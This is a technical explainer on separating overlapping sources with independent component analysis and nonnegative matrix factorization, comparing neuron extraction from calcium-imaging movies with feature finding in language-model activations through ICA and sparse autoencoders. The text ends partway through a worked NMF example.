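# Separating Overlapping Sources from a Strong Background: Independent Component Analysis, Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and the Features Inside Neural Networks

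## The problem: recovering sources from their mixture

Blind source separation is the task of recovering hidden signals from recordings in which they overlap, without knowing beforehand what the signals are or how they mixed. The hidden signals are called sources, and each measured quantity is a channel, which usually picks up several sources at once. The problem arises in audio, brain imaging and, more recently, the study of artificial neural networks.

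Neuroscientists who want to watch many neurons at once often film calcium instead of measuring voltage. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires and makes a protein that researchers have introduced into the cell glow more brightly. Researchers can follow hundreds of neurons for months with a miniature microscope on the head of a freely moving mouse, according to *Diving into the brain* (Campos, Walker and Mollard, 2020), a practical guide to such recordings. But neurons overlap in the films, so a single pixel can collect light from several cells, and a bright background fluctuates behind them. Outlining each visible cell and averaging the pixels inside does not separate two cells that share pixels.

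Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, face a similar problem. A language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A single coordinate (one number in the list) seldom means anything by itself. Even individual neurons inside a layer are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. So researchers look for features, hypothesised sources that each correspond to something the network represents and that overlap across the coordinates much as cells overlap across pixels.

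### One model for both recordings

Zhou, Resendez and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals from microendoscopic video*, write a calcium movie as

Y = AC + B + E

The recording is modeled as Y = AC + B + E, where Y has one row per pixel and one column per frame. Each column of A is one neuron's footprint, meaning how much light it sends to each pixel, and each row of C is one neuron's activity over time. The product AC sums the contributions of all the neurons. B is the background, and E is measurement noise, which is assumed to be Gaussian and uncorrelated across pixels and frames.

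The physics of imaging cells provides much extra information. A cell cannot emit negative light, so A and C contain no negative numbers, and each cell covers only a small patch of the image. Its activity also has a typical shape over time. *A structured matrix factorization framework for large scale calcium imaging data analysis* (2014), an early statement of the approach, models the calcium level in each frame as a fixed fraction of the level in the previous frame, plus a nonnegative input from new spikes. It also treats the background as one fixed spatial pattern that brightens and dims as a whole. This pattern includes the resting glow of the neurons of interest and light from the neuropil, the tangle of fine nerve fibres between cell bodies. For recordings through a deep lens, Zhou and colleagues also include light from neurons outside the focal plane in the background. Much of B is therefore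 also neural activity, from cells that the analyst cannot resolve.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses an equation of the same form for a network. It writes one activation vector as h = Wf + ξ, where the columns of W are the feature directions, f lists how active each feature is, and ξ is a residual. Placing the vectors for many tokens side by side gives Y = AC + E, with W in place of A and no separate term for the background.

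| In the model | Calcium movie | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Channel (row of Y) | Pixel | Coordinate of the activation vector |
| Moment (column of Y) | Frame | Token |
| Source | Neuron | Feature |
| Direction (column of A) | Footprint of the neuron | Pattern that the feature adds across coordinates |
| Activity (row of C) | Calcium level over time | Strength of the feature at each token |
| Background (B) | Out-of-focus light, neuropil, blood flow | Signal common to most tokens, usually without its own term |
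| Noise (E) | Measurement noise | Whatever the features leave unexplained |

Fields differ more in their vocabulary for this problem than in their mathematics. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists sources, factors of variation, latent variables, features and concepts among different fields' names for the same hidden quantity.

The correspondence is looser in some rows than the table suggests. A network has no camera, so its "noise" is a label for structure that the fitted model has missed. The plus signs also have different justifications. Light from two cells physically adds up at a pixel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the residual stream at any layer is also a sum, of the token's initial embedding and the output of every block so far. But each block computes its output nonlinearly, so it is a further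 assumption that *features* add up.

In a small test of this, Klindt and colleagues gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the network's vectors for the separate pictures came close to its vector for the combined one. Over ten further examples, the match was well above their baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels gave no such match (p ≈ 0.88). The result is encouraging but covers only a handful of simple scenes in one kind of network.

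### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose two channels record two sources at two moments, with no background or noise. Below are two accounts of the same recording, in which rows are channels and columns are moments.

```
            directions      activities      recording

separate      [2  1]          [4  3]          [9  8]
              [1  3]     ×    [1  2]     =    [7  9]

merged        [2  3]          [3  1]          [9  8]
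              [1  4]     ×    [1  2]     =    [7  9]
```

Both accounts fit the recording perfectly, so no one could tell from the recording alone which is correct. The separate account has sources with directions (2, 1) and (1, 3). The merged account keeps (2, 1) but replaces (1, 3) with the sum of the two, (3, 4). Because the merged source already includes (2, 1), the activity of the (2, 1) source has to drop from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 1.

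The trick is general. Take any invertible matrix M and slip it, together with its inverse, between the two factors:

AC = (AM)(M⁻¹C)

The product stays the same, but the directions become AM and the activities become M⁻¹C. In the example, M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). With K sources, M has K² numbers to choose, and a longer recording does not reduce that freedom because the same M works for every moment.

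Some choices of M only reorder the sources, or double a direction and halve the matching activity, and these changes are unimportant. Researchers therefore call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine the sources uniquely apart from order, scale and sometimes sign. The merged account differs from the separate one by more than order, scale and sign, so this model is not identifiable under the current assumptions.

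An unconstrained background makes the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues point out that one could set the background B equal to the whole recording, which would fit the data perfectly but attribute none of it to neurons.

Every separation method therefore needs an assumption that the recording does not supply. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources vary independently of one another, and nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) assumes that directions and activities are never negative. Other methods assume that few sources are active at any moment. The fit cannot show whether the assumption was right. Shi and colleagues conclude that the same holds for neural networks, where different directions can explain the same activations and accurate reconstruction does not distinguish between them.

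### More features than coordinates

Two hypotheses extend the mixing model to language models. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations, and that the network expresses the concept more strongly by adding more of that direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, which applies to some concepts, from a strong version, which applies to all. They find good support for the weak version, because simple linear readouts detect many concepts and adding a direction to the activations often changes the output as expected. The strong version has counterexamples. Some models place the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which no single direction captures. Breaking up the whole activation vector into features assumes something close to the strong version.

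Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has channels. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. A calcium movie, by contrast, has far more channels than neurons. One widely used miniature microscope has a sensor of 752 by 480 pixels, or about 361,000 channels, and records a few hundred neurons.

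Shi and colleagues give an example in which a network stores two features in a single number and both can nearly always be recovered. Let the features f₁ and f₂ each be either 0 or 1, independently, and let the network store h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h is read as "f₁ is on" and a negative h as "f₂ is on". This fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is 0, just as when both are off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, both are on one time in 400, and the readout explains about 95% of the variance of each feature. The readout has to clip negative values to 0 to achieve this, since a purely linear readout explains at most 50%, however rare the features are.

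Whether large language models use superposition on a large scale, representing more features than they have neurons, is still an open question. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, usually motivate the idea but are weak evidence for it. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap or outnumber the neurons. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in language models as a hypothesis. If it is correct, conventional ICA cannot give every feature its own component, because it returns at most as many components as there are channels.

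### The sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for finding more directions than channels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It consists of two equations:

z = σ(Uh + b₁)

ĥ = Dz + b₂

The encoder, in the first equation, multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix U, adds a bias b₁ and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, which in the basic design sets negative values to zero. The result z is several times longer than h, and most of its entries should be zero. Each entry is the activity of one latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. The decoder, in the second equation, rebuilds h by multiplying each column of D by the activity of its latent, summing the results and adding a constant offset b₂. The columns of D, one direction per latent, form the dictionary. In terms of the mixing model,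 D estimates A and z estimates one column of C. The offset b₂ can represent a constant background, but a background that varies from token to token has to be represented by the latents or remain in the error.

Training adjusts U, D and the biases to make ĥ close to h, while a sparsity rule keeps most latents at zero. The original rule adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activities. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change smoothly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Later designs avoid the L1 penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest activities for each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

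The freedom of scale is no longer harmless here, because an SAE could lower the L1 penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking all its activities and lengthening all its directions to match. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length one, but the SAE can still merge sources. For the small recording above, with all directions scaled to length one, the penalty is 25.1 for the separate account and 23.9 for the merged one. If these were the only two options, training would lead to the merged account even if the separate sources had produced the recording.

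This is why Shi and colleagues call what an SAE returns a "latent" and what it is supposed to find a "feature". The researcher also picks the width of the dictionary, so a dictionary with 30 million latents does not show that the model has 30 million features.

### Neurons exist; features are a hypothesis

A neuron exists regardless of the method used to find it. If an algorithm splits one cell into two components, the answer is wrong, and other evidence can in principle expose the mistake. For instance, Campos and colleagues suggest recording the neurons of interest electrically and optically at the same time, in tissue outside the animal, to learn how closely the calcium signal follows the firing. Such independent knowledge of the real sources, called ground truth, is often missing in practice, but an algorithm's answer is still right or wrong without it.

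That is much less clear for a network feature. Barez and colleagues describe identifiability as recovery of the true underlying features, "if such features exist". Klindt and colleagues assume that a true set of hidden variables lies behind the data, but concede that this assumption is "somewhat controversial". Some researchers suspect that features only emerge from how the network's parts interact, and are not stored objects.

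Experiments on SAEs give some reason for caution. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired up their latents as well as possible. The latents fell into two groups, those with a close counterpart in the other SAE and "orphans" with none. The orphans were often quite interpretable, so a latent that looks sensible in one run can be missing from the next.

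Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the latents are at least complete and indivisible. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some carried information the smaller one lacked. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and many of those directions broke down into combinations of others, just as (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The breakdown was partial, since Shi and colleagues report that about four of the second SAE's latents per direction explained 55% of the variance.

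None of this proves that features are unreal. A poor algorithm would give different answers on different runs even if the features were perfectly definite. Agreement also depends on the set-up. In a control by Leask and colleagues with two small dictionaries, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. A neuroscientist whose two runs disagree can check the results against the cells, but an interpretability researcher has no equivalent check. Artificial test cases help only in part. A researcher can build data from known features and train a network on it, but the network may merge features that tend to occur together. An SAE that recovered the merged feature would then describe the network correctly, even though that feature was not one of those used to build the data.

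Because the assumption largely determines the answer, we need to examine it separately from the fit. We first need to check whether it is true of the data. Nonnegativity is true of light, but the coordinates of a residual stream can take either sign. Even a true assumption may not make the answer unique. Both accounts of the small recording contain only positive numbers, so nonnegativity doesn't decide between them. We also need to know whether the output would show that the assumption is false. In calcium imaging it often does. Zhou and colleagues note that a badly estimated background leaks into the neurons' traces and makes neighbouring cells look far more correlated than they are. An SAE, however, returns a reconstruction whether or not the features fit its assumptions. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, the SAE can cover that circle with latents that each respond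 to one stretch of it, and each latent may look like a feature.

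## Separating sources by assuming independence

Independent component analysis (ICA) can tell apart the two accounts of the small recording above if the recording has a few thousand moments instead of two. In the merged account, the first activity is the true first activity minus the true second. If the true activities vary independently and by equal amounts, the merged ones have a correlation of about −0.71, because the true second activity contributes to both. Of the accounts that fit, ICA selects the one whose activities are closest to independent. Activities are independent when the value of one gives no information about the value of another.

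Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones, each of which records a weighted sum of both voices. Their basic model is the mixing equation without background or noise, x = As, with as many channels as sources.

### Centring, whitening and rotating

An ICA program first centres the data by subtracting each channel's mean. It then whitens them, which means rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated:

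x̃ = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

Here the columns of E are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of x, and the diagonal matrix D holds its eigenvalues. Multiplying by Eᵀ rotates the data onto their principal components, which are uncorrelated and ordered from most to least variance. D^(−1/2) then divides each component by its standard deviation, and E rotates the result back to the original axes.

Whitening removes about half of the K² free numbers that the matrix M had in the previous section. After whitening, the sources' directions must be at right angles, so M can only be a rotation, perhaps with a reflection. A rotation has K(K − 1)/2 free numbers, which for two sources is a single angle.

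That angle matters because uncorrelated activities can still be dependent. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of two variables that take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Their correlation is zero, but whenever one is nonzero the other must be 0. The last step of ICA is to find the rotation that removes this kind of dependence. In this example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the points to (±0.71, ±0.71) in all four combinations, which is what two independent coin flips would produce.

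### Mixtures look Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian (the bell curve) than the variables themselves are. A direction that isolates one source should therefore look less Gaussian than a direction that mixes several. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

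It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for heavy-tailed distributions and negative for flat ones. A uniform distribution has −1.2. For a mixture of two independent sources, y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, the kurtosis is

kurt(y) = cos⁴θ · kurt(s₁) + sin⁴θ · kurt(s₂)

With two uniform sources, this gives:

| Angle θ | Excess kurtosis of the projection |
|---|---|
| 0° (first source alone) | −1.20 |
| 15° | −1.05 |
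| 30° | −0.75 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | −0.60 |
| 60° | −0.75 |
| 90° (second source alone) | −1.20 |

The projection is least Gaussian exactly when it matches a source, so a program can find the sources by rotating the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible.

In an equal mixture of n sources of the same kind, each source has a weight of 1/√n, and the mixture has 1/n of their excess kurtosis. An on-or-off feature that is on 5% of the time has an excess kurtosis of about 15. An equal mixture of 768 such features, as many as there are channels in the residual stream of the early language model GPT-2 Small, has an excess kurtosis of about 0.02. Almost any random direction through a mixture of many sources will therefore look Gaussian, even if every source is extremely non-Gaussian.

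Kurtosis is convenient for proofs but fragile in practice. Because of the fourth power, one observation ten standard deviations from the mean counts as much as 10,000 observations at one standard deviation. It also has a blind spot: an on-off source that is on about 21% of the time has zero excess kurtosis without being at all Gaussian. FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja describe, can use log cosh y instead of the fourth power, which for large y grows only about as fast as y itself. It maximizes

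J(y) = (E[log cosh y] − E[log cosh ν])²

where ν is a Gaussian variable with variance 1. Starting from a random weight vector w, the program repeats the update

w ← E[x̃ tanh(wᵀx̃)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀx̃)] w

and rescales w to length one, until w stops changing apart from its sign. When it looks for several components, it keeps their weight vectors at right angles so that they do not all settle on the same source. Hyvärinen and Oja also justify the search for non-Gaussian directions without the central limit theorem. Among uncorrelated components, the set with the most non-Gaussianity in total, measured by entropy, is also the set with the least mutual information, which is how much the components reveal about one another.

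### What the theorem guarantees

Pierre Comon proved the central result in 1994, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives a compact modern statement. Suppose that x = As, the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and no source's direction is a linear combination of the others' (so there are no more sources than channels). Then any linear transformation of x that yields independent components recovers the sources, apart from their order, scale and sign. ICA programs conventionally set the scale by giving every component a variance of 1.

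Independent component analysis cannot separate two or more Gaussian sources from one another. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of data is round and any rotated pair of axes also gives two independent Gaussians. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because once the other directions are fixed, only one direction at right angles to them remains. Hyvärinen and Oja note that even if Gaussian noise fills several dimensions, the method can still find the non-Gaussian sources outside them.

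The guarantee depends on conditions that the program does not check. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that if the data do not come from independent sources, the procedure still returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find. Those directions may be interesting, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are sources.

### Calcium movies

Neuroscientists have separated cells this way since 2009, when Mukamel, Nimmerjahn and colleagues published a pipeline that applies principal component analysis (PCA) and then ICA. Kwan (2010) valued the pipeline in a commentary because it automated every step from fluorescence to spike trains. People could recognise a cell by its steady glow and sudden flashes, but simple segmentation programs could not.

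*Deconstruction of Vermal Cerebellum in Ramp Locomotion in Mice* (2022) used a typical procedure. The researchers shrank the frames, corrected them for movement and expressed each pixel as a relative change from its average brightness over about 15 minutes. PCA and ICA then produced components, each with a spatial filter and a time course, which investigators inspected without knowing the experimental conditions. ICA used skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, instead of kurtosis. Skewness suits calcium signals, which stay near a baseline and jump upwards when the cell fires. UMBC's *Calcium Imaging Data Analysis* describes a variant that also sorts the finished components by skewness, so that those most likely to be neurons come first. To set the scale, it outlines each component as an object and averages the pixel intensity inside. If two objects share pixels, averaging over the recorded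 movie would bring back some of the overlap that ICA had removed.

Analysts also have to decide whether to require independence of the time courses, the footprints, or a blend of the two. When Zhou and colleagues ran PCA/ICA alongside their own method, they gave temporal information a weight of 0.1, so the resulting components depended mostly on the footprints.

PCA comes first because a movie has far more pixels than neurons. Whitening every direction would amplify those that contain only noise until they matched the signal, so the analyst keeps only the leading principal components. *On the achievability of blind source separation for high-dimensional nonlinear source mixtures* (Isomura and Toyoizumi, 2018) proves that these components can retain every source, even if the mixing is nonlinear, when there are many sources and far more channels than sources. A calcium movie has enough channels,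 but the proof also assumes that random weights of similar size spread each source across them. Calcium movies don't fit this assumption, because a cell covers only a few dozen pixels while the background covers all of them.

PCA ranks directions by variance, so using it to reduce the data before ICA can discard weak sources, however non-Gaussian they are. Suppose a movie has 10,000 pixels and a uniform background that fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. A hundred neurons each cover 100 pixels of their own, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The background has a total variance of 10,000 and each neuron has 9, so the first principal component, which is almost pure background, accounts for about 92% of the variance. Zhou and colleagues kept enough principal components to capture over 90% of the *signal* variance. Applying the same threshold to the total variance of this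 movie would keep only one component and lose all hundred neurons before ICA.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption for neurons. Campos and colleagues warn that PCA/ICA identifies cells only if their activities are not synchronised and they do not occupy the same pixels. Two neurons that always fire together contribute (a₁ + a₂)c to the movie, where a₁ and a₂ are their footprints and c is their common activity. This is a single source, so no rotation will split it. Partial synchrony causes a subtler error when the analyst imposes independence over time. Whitening makes the components' time courses uncorrelated, so two neurons with a true correlation of 0.5 come out with a correlation of zero. Each component could still follow its own cell closely, with a correlation of up to 0.97 if the two share the error equally. That would be good enough for counting cells, but not for studying how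 neurons coordinate, because the correlation between them would be lost.

ICA has worked well on a different kind of brain recording, where the aim is to isolate whole patches of cortex and the artefacts that contaminate them. Weiser, Mullen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven segmentation of cortical calcium dynamics*, filmed the cortex of mice through the skull at 5.5 megapixels per frame. They first removed the strongest shared signal by subtracting the global mean, the average brightness of each frame, which they stored separately. They then used ICA to look for independent patterns across pixels.

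Many of the components were recognisable artefacts. Some traced blood vessels, with branches as fine as 12 micrometres, and others reflected movement or flaws on the imaging surface. Pure noise was easy to set aside because it varies independently from one frame to the next. The correlation between successive frames peaked at 0.13 for noise components and at 0.94 for the rest. Of the remaining components in mice with a calcium indicator, the researchers classed 73.5% as neural, 8.7% as vascular and 17.6% as other artefacts. They could then rebuild the film without the artefacts.

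They ran the same analysis on control mice, which gives some idea of the error rate. It classified an average of 235 components as neural in mice with the indicator, and 39 in the control mice, which had no indicator in any neuron. If the indicator mice have a similar number of false positives, about one in six of their "neural" components is not neural. The separation depended on having many channels. When the researchers lowered the resolution to 41 micrometres per pixel, the two peaks that distinguished signal from noise merged.

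### Language models

In 2023, Robert Huben, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published one of the first papers on SAEs for language models. They used ICA as a baseline and found that it performed worse than their SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) attributes ICA's weak reputation in interpretability partly to how people ran it. The 2023 baseline used an unoptimized FastICA routine from a standard software library, and such routines often fail to converge on language-model activations or return few usable components. Earlier work also hadn't tested ICA components systematically with human annotators or on downstream tasks. The 2023 comparison is therefore weak evidence about ICA itself.

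Liu and Han fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream vectors per layer. They made three changes to the usual procedure.

They first divided each activation vector by its length, a step they call row normalization. A few tokens have enormously long vectors, which otherwise dominate the whitening. They also relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has stopped moving, so a few oscillating components can cause a whole layer to fail. Liu and Han accept the layer if 95% of its components have settled, and they flag the others as unstable. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again. For GPT-2 Small, the first two changes had these effects:

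| Vectors used for fitting | Layers accepted, strict rule | Layers accepted, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Row-normalized | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The total number of iterations also fell, from 3,492 to 2,741. However, convergence only means that the algorithm has settled on an answer, which may be wrong. With both changes, nine layers converged using just 1,000 vectors, more than the five that converged using 3,000, even though 1,000 vectors are hardly enough to determine 768 directions.

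Row normalization also has the theoretical drawback of making feature activities somewhat dependent, even if they were independent in the network. A strongly active feature lengthens the vector, so dividing by the length shrinks the recorded activity of every other feature at that token.

Random directions had an excess kurtosis near zero in all three models, as the calculation with 768 features would suggest. The directions of public SAEs had clearly higher values, and ICA components had the highest. The ICA result mainly confirms that the optimizer worked, since it maximizes non-Gaussianity. The SAE result is more informative because those SAEs were not trained to find non-Gaussian directions. It suggests that the two methods pick up some of the same structure.

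#### Can people interpret the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model and had expert annotators label them. The annotators looked at the text where a component was strongest, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences, some that should activate the component and some that should not. They labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. Seven of the labels were low-confidence and explained the component only partly. A component in GPT-2 Small labeled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence of advice about fighting a dragon in a video game, and 0.2 on a parallel sentence about leaving before dinner.

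A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and six partly supported. This is reasonably strong evidence that the components respond to describable patterns, but weaker evidence that ICA finds such patterns better than other methods, because Liu and Han did not put SAE latents or random directions through the same procedure.

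Their full list of labels covers 150 components, ten of which had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators labelled only one of these ten with high confidence, compared with 126 of the other 140. This fits the theory well. When several directions are nearly Gaussian, ICA has little basis for choosing one rotation of them over another, so there is no reason to expect the directions it returns to mean anything.

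But selecting for high kurtosis favors components that depend on little preceding text. Liu and Han measured how much text a component needs by feeding the model longer and longer snippets until the component was again among the 15 strongest at the final token. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Many of the most non-Gaussian components detect a particular word, such as "after". A component that tracks a topic or an argument over a longer passage has a less sharply peaked distribution, which makes it harder for ICA to find.

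#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, includes a test called sparse probing. It selects the few features that best separate one class of texts from the others, such as world news from other news, and trains a simple classifier on those features alone. ICA was competitive with large public SAEs across eight datasets, and consistently beat PCA and ITDA, another method that needs little training. Its advantage over PCA shows that, on this test, choosing directions by non-Gaussianity worked better than choosing them by variance.

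A second benchmark deletes the features most associated with a class and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test deleted few features, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it with many deletions. This is partly because ICA has far fewer components, so deleting a given number removes a much larger share of them. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings.

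ICA also takes much less computing power than training SAEs. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, needed between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each SAE and, in total, over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

ICA and SAEs agree only in part. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE latent with the most similar direction, and most components had a moderately similar neighbour. In their GPT-2 Small sample, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a middle example of 0.44. The nearest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of roughly 0.15, so the middle example is a real match and the lowest is not. The neighbour in the middle example was also the most active SAE latent at the token where the ICA component peaked. Even when an ICA component and an SAE latent respond to the same sentence, they tend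 to activate differently. An SAE latent often peaks at one word, while an ICA component for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

### Do separately trained networks give the same components?

As the previous section described, SAEs trained from different random starting weights disagreed about many latents. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) study a related question, whether ICA finds the same components in two separately trained networks. Such networks may represent the same information in different coordinates, so that a linear map approximately converts one network's activations into the other's. Nelson and colleagues prove that whitening reduces this map to a rotation and that ICA reduces the rotation to a reordering of the components with some signs flipped. If the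 networks match only approximately, the remaining error grows by a limited amount at each step. The proof assumes that ICA converges well and that the activations are suitably non-Gaussian.

In practice, ICA resolved only some of the ambiguity. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch (relative to the spread of the activations) was 0.219 when the only adjustments allowed were reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. The best possible rotation, computed with access to both networks, reduced it to 0.150. ICA, applied to each network separately, reduced it to 0.202, which is 25% of the possible improvement. It achieved 40% for a pair of image classifiers and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of their input.

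Agreement between networks also doesn't guarantee that their representation is correct. Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" to mean that repeated training gives the same representation, and "structural identifiability" to mean that the representation matches the real factors behind the data. To prove structural identifiability, they have to assume that the real factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process generating the data roughly preserves distances.

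ICA worked very well on data they chose to suit those assumptions. On four sets of images with known factors, such as an object's position, they scored how far each component encoded only one factor. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.39 on average, or 0.65 after ICA, while the best specialised method they compared scored 0.59. On real microscope images of cells, they included a control that separates the effect of the rotation from that of the whitening. A classifier used whitened activations to detect whether researchers had disabled a particular gene. It did slightly but consistently better after an ICA rotation than after a random one, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

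### Are features independent, and are there few enough of them?

Features in language are very unlikely to be independent. Suppose a network has one feature for animals, on at 10% of tokens, and another for dogs, on at 2% of tokens and only when the animal feature is also on. Their correlation is 0.43. ICA returns uncorrelated components, so it cannot return both features. The pair closest to independent is dogs and *animals other than dogs*, with a correlation of −0.04. The direction of the dog component is then the sum of the network's dog and animal directions, the same kind of merger that turned (1, 3) into (3, 4) in the small recording. In this case, assuming independence favours the merged description over the true one.

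Liu and Han's own examples suggest such dependence. When GPT-2 Small processed the word "bank" in a sentence about a trip to the bank, the five strongest components in one layer included three whose labels relate to finance, organizations and currencies. Whitening makes the components' activities uncorrelated over the whole corpus, but components that are active on the same financial passages are probably not independent. Liu and Han measured how non-Gaussian, legible and useful their components are, but these tests don't show that the components are independent.

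The limit on the number of sources is stricter. ICA can return only d components from d channels, but under superposition there are more than d features. The extra features can even remove the differences in kurtosis between directions that ICA can use to find sources. For example, when three independent, equally strong sources with identically shaped distributions are mixed into two channels, with their directions 60 degrees apart, the excess kurtosis in every direction is half that of a single source. Maximizing kurtosis then can't favor one rotation over another, much as if the sources were Gaussian.

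How badly this affects a real model depends on how unequal the features are. If K independent sources are each scaled to a variance of 1 and the recording is whitened, the squared length of a source's whitened direction is the largest share of any component's variance that the source can supply. These squared lengths add up to d, so their average is d/K. If GPT-2 Small had 30,000 features, the average feature could supply at most about 2.6% of any component's variance. But the total need not be evenly divided, and a few hundred features could each supply almost all of one component's variance while the rest shared what was left.

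That is one way to reconcile Liu and Han's results with superposition. Legible components show that some patterns stand out strongly enough to have a direction nearly to themselves, but not that a model has only as many features as channels. Liu and Han accept this limit. They present ICA as a first look before heavier methods and suggest, as future work, versions that return more components than channels. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model could have tens of thousands of further features even though 142 of 150 components were labeled, and ICA can only spread the activity of those features over the components it returns.

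## Separating sources by assuming nonnegativity

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) does not need independent sources. It assumes only that directions and activities contain no negative numbers, so neurons that often fire together are no obstacle in principle. Given a number of components K, it looks for matrices A and C without negative entries that minimize the total squared error

‖Y − AC‖²

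Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made the method famous in 1999 by applying it to pictures of faces, where the directions it returned looked like noses, eyes and ears. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the demonstration with 13,232 photographs and 49 components, and again obtained parts of faces. Because the components can only add light, they cannot cancel one another's errors, which favours small parts that many faces share.

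Lee and Seung's algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates between two updates:

C ← C ⊙ (AᵀY) / (AᵀAC)

A ← A ⊙ (YCᵀ) / (ACCᵀ)

The symbol ⊙ and the division work entry by entry. For one source at one moment, the numerator in the update of C measures how much the recording overlaps with the source's direction, and the denominator measures how much the current reconstruction overlaps with it. If these are 30 and 40, the reconstruction contains too much of the source, and the update cuts its activity by a quarter. Multiplying a positive activity by a positive ratio keeps it positive, so the algorithm needs no separate step to enforce nonnegativity. The error never rises with an update, although the algorithm can converge to a poor solution.

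### Data inside a cone

Each moment of a recording is a point in a space with one axis per channel. Because the point is a sum of source directions with nonnegative weights, it lies inside the cone whose edges are those directions. The directions are nonnegative too, so the cone lies in the region where every coordinate is nonnegative. Without noise, any cone with K edges that contains all the points and lies in that region is a valid NMF solution.

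With two channels, the cone is a wedge. The small recording in the first section had the points (9, 7) and (8, 9), which lie on lines from the origin with slopes of 0.78 and 1.13. A wedge fits if its lower edge has a slope between 0 and 0.78 and its upper edge has a slope of at least 1.13. The separate account (slopes 0.5 and 3) and the merged account (slopes 0.5 and 1.33) both fit.

Other recordings leave no such freedom. Suppose two cells overlap in the middle one of three pixels, and each cell has one frame to itself:

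```
                footprints      activities       recording

solo              [2  0]        [4  0  3]        [8  0  6]
                  [1  1]    ×   [0  2  1]    =   [4  2  4]
                  [0  3]                         [0  6  3]
```

Any other exact factorization with two components would have footprints AM and activities M⁻¹C, for some invertible matrix M. Only the first cell contributes to the top pixel, so the top row of AM is twice the first row of M. Footprints can't be negative, so the first row of M can't contain a negative number. The bottom pixel gives the same result for the second row. By the same argument, the two frames with a single active cell show that M⁻¹ is nonnegative. A matrix and its inverse can both be nonnegative only if they just reorder and rescale the components, so the factorization is unique up to order and scale.

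Now let the first cell also glow, with strength 2, in the second frame:

```
                footprints      activities       recording

separate          [2  0]        [4  2  3]        [8  4  6]
                  [1  1]    ×   [0  2  1]    =   [4  4  4]
                  [0  3]                         [0  6  3]

merged            [2  2]        [4  0  2]        [8  4  6]
                  [1  2]    ×   [0  2  1]    =   [4  4  4]
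                  [0  3]                         [0  6  3]
```

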